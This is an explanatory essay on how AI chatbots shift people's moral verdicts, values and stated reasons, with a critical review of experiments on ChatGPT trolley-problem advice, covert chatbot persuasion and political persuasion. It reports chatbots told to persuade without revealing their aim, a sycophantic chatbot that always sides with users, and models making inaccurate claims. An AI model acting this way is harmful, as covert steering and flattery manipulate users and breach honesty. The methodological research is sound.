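# How AI influence changes moral judgments, values and justifications, and how to tell these changes apart

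## What can change: the verdict, the values or the reasons

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can influence people's moral views by answering questions about lying, fairness and family duties, often with reasons. Someone who reads such an answer may judge the case differently, give new weight to the values at stake, or only find better words for an opinion they already held. Researchers often treat all three changes as persuasion, but showing each one requires different evidence.

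A dilemma about a used laptop helps to distinguish the verdict, the values and the reasons. Someone agrees to sell the laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports experiments on AI advice that used this dilemma. For the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each side. The argument for taking the higher offer focused on what the extra $100 could buy and added that the uncle would "likely understand your decision as a smart financial move". The argument for keeping the promise appealed to "trust and integrity, values that transcend any monetary gain".

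Imagine five sellers who all begin by thinking that they should keep the promise, and who then talk it over with an AI.

Anna learns from the AI that a local shop sells refurbished laptops of the same model for $200. She had worried that her uncle would have to go without a computer. Now she knows he would lose nothing, so she favours the online buyer. She cares about promises as much as before.

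Bilal learns nothing new about the laptop or the uncle. But the conversation keeps returning to what he could do with the money, and by the end, keeping his word matters less to him. He favours the online buyer too, and if asked, he would also be laxer about a promise to a colleague.

Clara switches because the AI told her to. Had it told her to sell to her uncle, she would have stayed where she was.

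Dan does not change his verdict. He used to say that you don't cheat family, but now he talks about trust and integrity, which is how the AI put it.

Eva tells the researcher that she would sell the laptop online, because she guesses that the researcher hopes for that answer. Then she goes home and sells it to her uncle for $200, which she thinks is the right thing to do.

A researcher who asks for an opinion before and after the conversation will record the same change in Anna, Bilal, Clara and Eva, and no change in Dan. But only Bilal came to care less about promises, and Eva's opinion never changed.

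### Verdicts and reasons

A *verdict* is a person's stated moral judgment on a particular case. Landes and colleagues collected verdicts with a slider that ran from the egoistic option to the altruistic one. A person can change their verdict without changing their own view, as Eva did, and this is called *compliance*.

A *stated justification* consists of the reasons a person gives for a verdict when asked or when writing. An *operative reason* is a consideration that actually moved the person, so that without it the verdict would have been different. Anna's operative reason for keeping the promise was her uncle's need for a computer, and her verdict changed when he no longer needed one. She may never have mentioned his need, and if a researcher had asked her at the start, she might well have said that a promise is a promise.

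The definition can mislead when either of two considerations would be enough to settle the matter. If Anna had two such considerations in mind, removing one would leave her verdict unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had played no part. Ratings on a fine scale help a little, because a consideration that does not decide the verdict may still shift her rating by some points.

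Clara's reason for her verdict is the recommendation itself. This is deference, which means adopting a verdict because an adviser recommends it, not because one sees the force of the reasons. Landes and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a friend who advises you against buying an expensive mountain bike. The friend knows nothing special about your taste in bikes, so you have little reason to defer. But if the friend reminds you that you only want to cycle five flat, paved miles to work, you can see for yourself that the bike would be a mistake. They add that people often do both at once, giving some weight to the argument and some to the person who makes it. Real users of AI will therefore seldom rely on the recommendation alone, as Clara does.

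### Values, and why they can tilt for an hour

A *value* is a goal or standard that a person applies across many situations, such as loyalty or personal success. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used account of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists six features on which theorists broadly agree. Values are beliefs closely tied to feeling, and they concern desirable goals. They hold across situations, so that honesty matters at work, in sport and among friends. They serve as standards for judging actions and people. Each person ranks them by importance, and the ranking guides action, because nearly every choice serves some values at the expense of others. Their reach across situations distinguishes values from attitudes and norms, which usually concern a specific act or object.

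This makes it risky to infer someone's values from a single verdict. Schwartz groups specific values under ten broad ones. Loyalty, honesty and responsibility belong to benevolence, the care for people one deals with often, while wealth belongs to power. The laptop case can be a choice between benevolence and power, but benevolence isn't the only value that could lead a seller to keep the promise. Honouring one's elders falls under conformity, returning favours under security, and preserving one's public image under power. Sellers who reach the same verdict may therefore be acting on quite different values: concern for the uncle, respect for an older relative, or a wish not to look mean in front of the family.

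Survey researchers have found that answers meant to measure people's values can also reflect the economy. Schwartz describes a popular four-item test that sorted people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they chose for their country. When Clarke and colleagues replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists rose or fell substantially, depending on whether the country was suffering from inflation or unemployment. Similarly, a verdict about a laptop may reflect the price of laptops as well as the person's values.

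Theorists expect values to be stable because of where they come from. Schwartz traces them to inborn needs and temperament, to a person's place in society (age, education, occupation) and to personal experiences such as migration or trauma. A ten-minute chat changes none of these. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) therefore assumes that a person's overall hierarchy of values changes slowly, over years.

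They distinguish this hierarchy from the values that are active while someone makes a particular judgment. A *value priority* is how much weight a person gives one value relative to others at a given time. (Schwartz also uses this term for the lasting order, so its meaning depends on the author.) Priorities can shift quickly because an idea someone has just used comes to mind more easily and affects how they interpret the next situation. This effect fades with time. An AI can shift priorities this way without recommending anything. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a person who must choose between a better-paid job in another city and a partner who wants to stay. The AI lists points on both sides and leaves the choice open, but it writes more about the career.

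There is good evidence that priorities can change. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments designed to shift people's values, which produced small to medium effects, and a half-hour intervention whose effects lasted at least four weeks. Those experiments targeted particular values, for instance by asking people to analyse their reasons for holding them. Rahman and colleagues also found a shift after conversations with an AI that was not designed to target particular values, but it had largely gone by the next task. If Bilal is still lax about promises next month, his values have changed. If he is his old self by the evening, only his priorities changed, though he may already have sent the laptop to a stranger.

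### Where verdicts come from

Psychologists disagree about how well people can report why they judge as they do. If people could do this reliably, it would be easy to tell whether their verdict, their values or their reasons had changed.

Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that people usually make a moral judgment first and find reasons for it afterwards. The paper opens with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the siblings used contraception. They mention emotional harm, although the story rules it out. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it was wrong but just know it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

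Haidt explains this with the social intuitionist model. He defines an intuition as a judgment that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Intuition produces the verdict, and people usually reason afterwards, consciously and in steps, to defend it.

In Haidt's model, other people can change a person's moral verdict in two ways. In reasoned persuasion, they do it with arguments, though Haidt supposes that these work by triggering new feelings and not by the force of their logic. In social persuasion, the mere fact that friends or allies have judged a certain way sometimes produces only outward conformity and sometimes changes private opinion as well. *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum* later defended this point against critics who thought Haidt had reduced social influence to compliance. Haidt also allows that people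 can reason their way alone to a verdict against their intuition, or find a competing intuition by imagining themselves in another's place. He thinks that both are uncommon, and that reasoning alone overrides the first intuition mainly when that intuition is weak.

Haidt cites a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter as evidence that people misreport the causes of what they do. Volunteers took a dummy pill that supposedly produced the same symptoms as electric shock. They then put up with four times as much shock as people without that explanation, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter said they had made the connection. One of the others thought building radios as a teenager might have got him used to shocks, so his stated justification differed from the operative reason, which was the pill. Much of Haidt's evidence, like this experiment, comes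 from outside morality, and he offered his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

Haidt's rationalist critics accept that intuitions are fast and ask what shaped them. Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, describe anger at a student who missed an exam turning to sympathy on the news of a death in the student's family. The sympathy is immediate, but a new belief caused it. Someone who has thought hard about stem cell research may likewise respond to the topic instantly from then on. Many other questions, such as what we owe our friends, have no immediate gut answer. The laptop case seems to me closer to these questions than to incest.

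A promise to an uncle is more like those everyday questions than like a taboo. Even on Haidt's account, reasoning can have some influence here because the first intuition is weak.

The critics also hold that dumbfounded people do have reasons. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), May argues that much reasoning is unconscious. For example, people watching a film's opening scene can work out that two characters have just quarrelled without spelling out the steps. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, suggest that people who condemn the siblings may be responding to the risk of harm, even though no harm followed. McHugh and colleagues tested such replies in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020). Few participants consistently applied, articulated and endorsed harm-based reasons, and dumbfounding still appeared after the researchers excluded everyone who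 both gave and endorsed a reason. These results are evidence against the view that people apply a harm principle they already have in mind, but weaker evidence against an unconscious sensitivity to risk, which need not be consistent.

Kumar and May add that even reasons people find after the verdict can shape later verdicts, because people want to live up to what they have said, especially to friends and family. Dan's new talk of integrity did not change his verdict about the laptop, but it might influence him the next time he is tempted to break his word.

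### What an AI's arguments should do

If Haidt is right, an AI's arguments will change a verdict only when they stir a new feeling, perhaps by making the seller picture the uncle's disappointment. A sound argument that stirs no feeling will leave the verdict unchanged but appear later in the justification, so there should be many people like Dan. The recommendation alone might change the verdict through social persuasion, although Haidt had friends, allies and acquaintances in mind, and a chatbot may not count as one. Refuting a person's stated reasons should achieve little, which Haidt compares to wagging a dog's tail by hand to make it happy.

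The rationalists should expect good arguments to persuade people more than bad ones, and the change to carry over to other cases where the same reason applies. Both sides can explain Anna's case, since a new fact can prompt a new feeling as easily as a new inference. A changed verdict after an argument therefore doesn't show which side is right. A better test is to vary the quality of the argument while keeping its conclusion the same.

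Experiments have given little support to the simple rationalist prediction that stronger arguments do more to change moral judgments. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave people either a strong or a weak argument defending consensual sibling incest and reported that the argument's strength mattered more when people had time to reflect. Two larger replications with Czech students, in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), did not find this. Among 347 students, the argument's strength had no detectable effect. Among 717, it had a very small effect, which did not depend on time to reflect.

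Reasons may affect a verdict more when people consider them before deciding. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people decided a dilemma and then considered reasons for their choice, against it, or both. Few changed their decision. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023), people were asked to think about reasons before they decided. In all three experiments, this made their verdicts follow moral norms more closely than gut responses did, which is evidence against the idea that people only think of reasons afterwards. However, participants in the first experiment also knew they would have to explain some of their answers, which may account for part of the effect there. Participants also thought of their own reasons rather than getting them from an adviser. Still, an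 AI probably has more influence over someone who has yet to form a view than over someone who has already given a verdict, and many experiments ask for a verdict before they show the advice.

On either account a person's own explanation is weak evidence of the operative reason. The observations below do not depend on it.

| What changed | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A factual belief (Anna) | The belief moves with the verdict, and the verdict moves back if the person learns that the supposed fact was false. |
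| A value priority (Bilal, if he recovers by evening) | Gain outweighs loyalty in questions that have nothing to do with the laptop, but the tilt soon fades. |
| A value (Bilal, if he does not) | The same tilt is there weeks later, across many situations that the AI never discussed. |
| The verdict, through deference (Clara) | A bare recommendation moves the verdict as far as one with good reasons, and the opposite recommendation moves it the other way. |
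| The stated justification alone (Dan) | The verdict stays put while the reasons come to resemble the AI's, and taking those considerations out of the case does not alter the verdict. |
| Only what the person tells the researcher (Eva) | The new verdict disappears when the person answers in private or has a real laptop to sell. |

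## Showing that the AI moved the verdict at all

Before asking whether a conversation changed Anna's beliefs or Bilal's values, a researcher has to show that the AI changed their answers at all. Suppose someone rates an act 7 out of 9 for wrongness, talks to a chatbot for five minutes and then rates the same act 6. The chatbot may have persuaded them, but they may also have spent longer thinking about the case, or wavered between 6 and 7 from the start. To find out, researchers would need to know how the same person would have answered without the chatbot's argument. They can't observe that, so they estimate it by comparing groups.

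### Letting chance choose the AI's side

The cleanest comparison randomly assigns people to receive an AI's argument for one verdict or for the opposite verdict. On average, the two groups start with the same views and spend the same amount of time thinking about the case. If their verdicts afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the side the AI took caused the difference.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether its advice changes people's moral verdicts (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They asked the chatbot several times, in slightly different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents, together with one of two versions of the trolley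 problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger onto the track. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a moral advisor.

In both dilemmas, people approved of the sacrifice more often after reading an argument for it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority verdict. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference.

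However, the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. They had planned this exclusion, and people who never took in the advice reveal little about its influence. But participants were tested after giving their verdict, so whether they passed may have depended on how they had responded to the advice. Someone who dismissed the argument may also have forgotten which side it took. In that case, the analysis excluded people whom the AI had not moved, and the effect among all participants would be smaller than reported.

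Everyone in the experiment also received advice, so the results show that the two arguments led to different verdicts, but not whether both had an effect. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan and compared the results with those of 111 people who received no advice. Of these, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. Advice moved verdicts in both directions in the switch dilemma, but had no detectable effect in the bridge dilemma.

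Ikeda says the no-advice group revealed this. But people advised to push and people advised not to push also gave similar answers, which conflicts with the American result regardless of how the no-advice group answered. The no-advice group also completed all four of Ikeda's tasks in an earlier survey, while later participants saw only one. Ikeda did not randomly assign people to the no-advice group, so it is only a rough baseline.

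### Asking people whether the AI influenced them

Asking people whether the advice had changed their minds would be much simpler. When Krügel and colleagues asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it. This figure doesn't prove that anyone was wrong, since many of them probably would have made the same judgment.

The better evidence comes from the verdicts people thought they would have reached on their own. Each person read a randomly assigned argument, so if people could subtract its influence, both groups should have named the same verdicts on average. Instead, those who had read an argument for the sacrifice more often thought they would have approved of the sacrifice anyway. In three of the four comparisons, this gap was no smaller than the gap between the groups' actual verdicts.

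Participants were less confident about other people. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

People whose verdicts were influenced by an AI may not notice the influence, or may prefer not to admit it. Either way, their own reports are a poor measure of it. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment with 965 students in which many who had changed their answers said their opinions had stayed the same.

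This is a problem for another of Ikeda's analyses, which looked for the kind of person advice influences most. Ikeda counted people as influenced if their verdict differed from the one they said they would have given without advice, so anyone who mistook the AI's view for their own earlier view would count as unmoved.

### Asking once or twice, and choosing a comparison group

Krügel and colleagues asked for a verdict only after the advice. Researchers can instead ask before and after, which lets them account for each person's starting point. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, calculated that this takes about 1,000 people with one measurement, but only 200 to 600 with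 two.

People who are asked the same question twice may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or work out what the study is about. Clifford and colleagues found no sign that asking twice distorted the results of six experiments. Jordan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13,163 people and found that asking twice made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend it in most cases, because the gain in precision outweighs the loss. Their experiments concerned political opinions such as support for foreign aid, and people may feel more committed to a moral verdict.

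Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, may have run into this problem. They asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and told them, at random, that an AI had found that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or how many children a patient supported. In the first experiment, 91 people received this feedback after making ten choices, and it did not detectably change their next ten. In the second, the feedback came before any choices. People told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it in 56% of choices, against 45% in a group without feedback, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The feedback about children had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suspected that people in the first experiment had already settled on a rule.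 But the second experiment also used different choices and different wording for the feedback, so the timing may not explain the different results.

The comparison group's task matters as much as the timing. A group that gets no advice shows which verdicts people reach by themselves. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) used such a group to find the usual answers to 18 moral dilemmas, so that a simulated AI could contradict them. But people who talk to an AI also spend more time on the task, and giving the comparison group an unrelated chat controls for that. In a reading experiment, an irrelevant text can serve the same purpose. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a test in which 7,996 readers rated political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. Each reader got five paragraphs, one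 of them on an unrelated topic such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

If the comparison group chats about pets or reads about lighthouses, only the people who talk to the AI about the moral case are prompted to think about it. Thinking for five minutes about a promise to an uncle might change someone's verdict whichever side the AI took. To rule this out, a study could have the comparison group discuss the same case with an AI that takes no side, or randomly assign which side the AI argues.

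To show that an AI persuades better than a person would, a study also needs a group that hears counterarguments from a person. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), an AI argued against older people's verdicts, and about 32% reversed their verdict in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. The study had no group that heard counterarguments from a human, so the paper cautions against attributing the reversals to the AI in particular.

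### Five minutes with a chatbot in Hong Kong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a short chat can change people's morals for weeks, which is a stronger claim than Krügel and colleagues made. Their 53 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, read eight short scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. On scales from 1 to 9, participants rated how immoral each act was (from "not at all" to "extremely") and how much punishment it deserved.

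After rating a scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario, and in the other four, a neutral topic, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the scenario again. Fourteen to sixteen days later, 47 of them rated all eight scenarios once more.

If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, for example by bringing up the pressure someone was under or the chance of undoing the harm. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties of a person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to make these points through questions and comparisons and never to reveal its aim.

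The table gives the average immorality ratings of the 26 people for whom the chatbot argued in both directions. The last row is not from the study, and the next part explains it.

| | Chatbot argued for leniency | Chatbot argued for strictness | Neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 7.494 | 3.192 | 5.404 |
| Right after the chat | 7.100 | 4.442 | 5.404 |
| Two weeks later | 6.968 | 4.673 | 5.365 |
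| Second rating expected without any persuasion, if the retest correlation is 0.8 | 7.076 | 3.634 | 5.404 |

Ratings moved in the chatbot's direction in both cases, and two weeks later they still differed significantly from the first ratings. They hardly changed after neutral chats. The further movement after the day of the chat was not significant in either direction (p > 0.999 for both), so the ratings are not good evidence that the effect grew over the two weeks, although Teng and colleagues write in their abstract that it did.

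The results for punishment were uneven. When the researchers combined both directions, the chatbot shifted punishment ratings right after the chat but not two weeks later. When they analyzed the directions separately, arguments for strictness had no significant effect at first, but two weeks later the average punishment rating had risen from 3.231 to 4.250 (p = 0.039). Arguments for leniency had no significant effect at either time. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to change immorality ratings, not punishment ratings, and that punishing is a separate response from judging an act wrong. That may explain a weak effect, but not why the two analyses found it at different times.

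The paper's title also refers to values, but the study measured only participants' verdicts on the same eight scenarios each time. Someone who becomes more forgiving of the manager who promoted a relative may still care about fairness as much as before.

### Regression to the mean

Teng and colleagues stress that the same people became stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, each time in the direction the chatbot was pushing. But in both cases the ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, and they would tend to move that way even without a chatbot.

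A rating reflects a person's lasting view and passing influences, such as mood or a detail that happened to stand out. Among people who give an 8, more are judging unusually harshly than unusually leniently. When they rate the act again, the passing influences will have changed, and their average rating will usually be lower. People who gave a 2 will, on average, give a higher rating the second time. This is called regression to the mean. The chatbot's rule was to lower high ratings and raise low ones, so in both cases regression would shift the average rating in the direction the chatbot was pushing.

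How much regression to expect depends on the retest correlation, which describes how closely people's second ratings follow their first when nothing has happened in between. At 1, there is no regression. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, then:

expected second rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

The neutral rounds suggest an average rating of 5.404. If the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8, the expected second rating for the scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency is 5.404 + 0.8 × (7.494 − 5.404) = 7.076, a fall of 0.42 points without any persuasion. The actual fall was 0.39 points right after the chat and 0.53 points two weeks later. Regression to the mean could therefore explain all of the immediate change and most of the later one.

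For strictness, the formula gives 5.404 + 0.8 × (3.192 − 5.404) = 3.634, a rise of 0.44 points. Ratings rose by 1.25 points immediately and by 1.48 after two weeks, so regression to the mean explains only about a third of the change. The correlation would have to be as low as 0.43 for regression to explain all of the immediate rise.

The result for leniency looks a little better with all 47 people who completed the follow-up. Their ratings fell by 0.50 points right after the chat, and by the same calculation, regression accounts for 0.38 of those points. The true correlation may also differ from 0.8. It is probably higher over five minutes, because people remember their answers, and it may be lower over two weeks.

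The steady average in the neutral rounds does not show that individual ratings stayed the same. Those rounds included both high and low first ratings, so falls and rises could cancel out. The researchers' overall persuasion score has the same weakness. After a persuasive chat, they counted any move towards the middle as a success, but after a neutral chat, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative, whatever the first rating.

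Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and split the neutral rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below. Right after the chat, ratings had not changed significantly in either group, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed significantly. The difference was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) and borderline for leniency (p = 0.045). This addresses the problem well for the immediate effect, and it suggests my assumed correlation of 0.8 is too low for a five-minute gap.

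This comparison works less well for the lasting effect. By the follow-up, neutral ratings that had started above 5 had also fallen significantly (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this stability as a sign that persuasion lasted, but the gap between scenarios with and without persuasion had narrowed. They compared the first ratings with the second, and the second with the third. To find out how much of the persuasion remained, they would have needed to compare the first with the third, using the same neutral rounds divided by starting rating.

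A study can let the AI argue against each person's view and still avoid this problem. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned whether people would hear arguments against their own opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. For people in the comparison group, they noted which side the AI would have argued and counted movement towards that side as positive. Regression to the mean then affects both groups equally, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. One openly persuasive chat moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with a chat about autumn. AI can evidently change opinions by more than regression to the mean explains, at least on economic policy.

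The Hong Kong participants also did both persuasive and neutral rounds, so one round could affect the next. Someone who has just heard excuses for the manager may go easier on the teacher, even if the next chat is a neutral one about cats. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that in a simple experiment with two conditions, this carryover cancels out if it is equal on average whichever condition comes first. If it is not, averaging the two rounds gives a result off by half the difference between the two carryover effects. With eight rounds in random order, the calculation is more complicated and the bias could go either way. Assigning each person to only one kind of chat would avoid this bias.

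### Demand effects

Eva told the researcher what she thought the researcher wanted to hear. Psychologists call it a *demand effect* when participants change their answers because they have guessed the purpose of a study. Someone who rates an act, hears a chatbot make excuses for it and then sees the same question again can probably guess what the study is testing.

As precautions, Teng and colleagues excluded psychology students and had the experimenter tell participants that she or he could not understand Chinese, the language of the chats. Telling them this may have made participants more comfortable speaking freely, but they still knew that researchers would see their ratings.

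Researchers can test how much such guesses could matter by encouraging them. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted. If one group thinks the researchers hope for high answers and another thinks they hope for low ones, the answers people would give without this pressure should lie between the two groups' answers, as long as the deliberate hints are at least as strong as any the original study gave by accident. Across 11 standard tasks, the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, so demand effects are probably modest in most experiments.

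In the pilot for the Hong Kong study, the standard deviation for a single scenario ranged from about 2.0 to 2.8 points. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations would therefore be 0.3 to 0.4 points, about as large as the immediate shift towards leniency but much smaller than the shift towards strictness.

This is only a rough guide, because the tasks were quite different. They measured attitudes to time, risk and uncertainty, among other things, according to a World Bank blog post on the paper. Five minutes of one-sided questions may also be a stronger hint than a sentence in the instructions. A study of AI advice should measure its own demand effects. After the chat, the researchers could tell some participants that they expect ratings to rise and tell others that they expect ratings to fall. If people still move in the AI's direction after hearing that the researchers expect the opposite,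 a wish to please is an unlikely explanation. The tests of compliance described later are needed to find out whether people have also changed their private view.

### Whether people noticed

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. After each chat, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing it was. The persuasive and neutral chatbots received similar ratings on both.

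This is weak evidence. A person can like a chatbot and still see that it is steering them. It is also unclear what it means for a chatbot to be convincing about cats and dogs. With only 53 people, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the ratings were equal.

Velez and colleagues asked people more directly whether a chatbot was trying to persuade them. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to slip in arguments about basic income whenever the conversation allowed, while others used the ordinary version. The two groups trusted their chatbots about equally, but the first group agreed more often that theirs was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased. These differences were small, at 0.13 and 0.12 standard deviations, but asking only about trust would have missed them.

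Noticing a chatbot's bias may not protect people from it either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner, but the warning did not reliably make them less convinced that they had been in the right.

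In a study like the one in Hong Kong, researchers could test awareness by asking people after the last rating whether the chatbot had tried to change their verdict, in which direction, and whether it had succeeded. Some people will correctly name the direction and still deny that the chatbot affected them. If their verdicts moved as far as everyone else's, they noticed the attempt but not its effect.

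## Ruling out a change in factual beliefs

Once a study has shown that an AI changed people's verdicts, the next step is to check whether it did so by changing their factual beliefs. The AI changed Anna's verdict on the laptop this way, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it made her more selfish.

A change in factual beliefs is easy to mistake for a change in values because short moral scenarios leave many facts open. In the Hong Kong study by Teng and colleagues, a participant who judged the teacher less harshly after the chat may have come to care less about the student, or may just have pictured a more exhausted teacher or a lighter blow.

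### Two routes to the same verdict

A small model makes the problem precise. Suppose Anna and Bilal are judging a rule that would let their city quarantine travellers during an outbreak. Their support depends on how many lives they think it would save, how much weight they give to lives, and what they think it would cost in rights:

support = weight on lives × believed lives saved − believed cost to rights

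Both start by giving each life saved a weight of 2, expect the rule to save three lives, and rate its drawbacks at 4. Their support is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, so they are mildly in favour.

Then they each talk to an AI. Anna learns that the disease is less deadly than she thought, and now expects the rule to save only two lives. Bilal still expects it to save three, but the conversation makes saving lives matter less to him, so his weight drops from 2 to 4/3. Both end up with a support of 0.

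A researcher can rule out a change in factual beliefs by asking about a new rule and stating the facts, for example that it will save six lives at a cost of 4.

| | Weight on lives | Believed lives saved | Support for the first rule | Support for the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the chat | 2 | 3 | 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 | 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 |
| Anna, afterwards | 2 | 2 | 2 × 2 − 4 = 0 | 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 |
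| Bilal, afterwards | 4/3 | 3 | 4/3 × 3 − 4 = 0 | 4/3 × 6 − 4 = 4 |

Anna supports the new rule as strongly as she would have before the chat, but Bilal supports it only half as strongly as he would have. The question distinguishes them because the researcher has specified the facts. If the question were about another quarantine rule with the facts left unspecified, Anna would apply her new belief about the disease and rate the rule lower than before, as Bilal does.

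A single new case can't show which weight changed. If the AI had raised Bilal's weight on rights from the model's value of 1 to 1.5 and left his weight on lives at 2, his support for the first rule would also have fallen to 0, and his support for the new one would be 2 × 6 − 1.5 × 4 = 6. Real ratings are too noisy for researchers to reliably distinguish a 6 from a 4 or an 8, so a study needs several cases in which the effects on lives and on rights vary separately.

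### How much AI persuasion depends on information

AI can change factual beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory, responding to that evidence, or discussed a neutral topic. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second.

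In the first experiment, participants' belief in the theory ten days and two months later did not differ significantly from their belief right after the chat. A verdict that stays changed for weeks may therefore rest on a lasting change in factual belief, so the two-week follow-up in Hong Kong can't show that values were involved. Belief in conspiracy theories the AI had not discussed also fell by about 3 points. So a change that spreads to new topics may be a change in factual beliefs too, unless the researcher has held the facts constant.

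Those participants were judging whether something had happened, not whether it was right. Political opinions are closer to moral verdicts, because they depend on both facts and values. The largest study of how AI changes political opinions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

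The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions, such as to present plenty of facts and evidence, to tell stories, or to connect its position to the listener's core moral values. The instruction to use facts worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to moral values worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

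Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. When they compared the instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. In the accepted manuscript, they add that they found the same pattern using participants' own ratings of how much they had learned.

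Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but 62% were accurate instead of 78%. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

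The false claims may not have persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Lin and colleagues found that facts played a similar role in experiments on voters. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Waldron reports that the chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in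 *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that conversations about policy changed more minds than conversations about a candidate's personality, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

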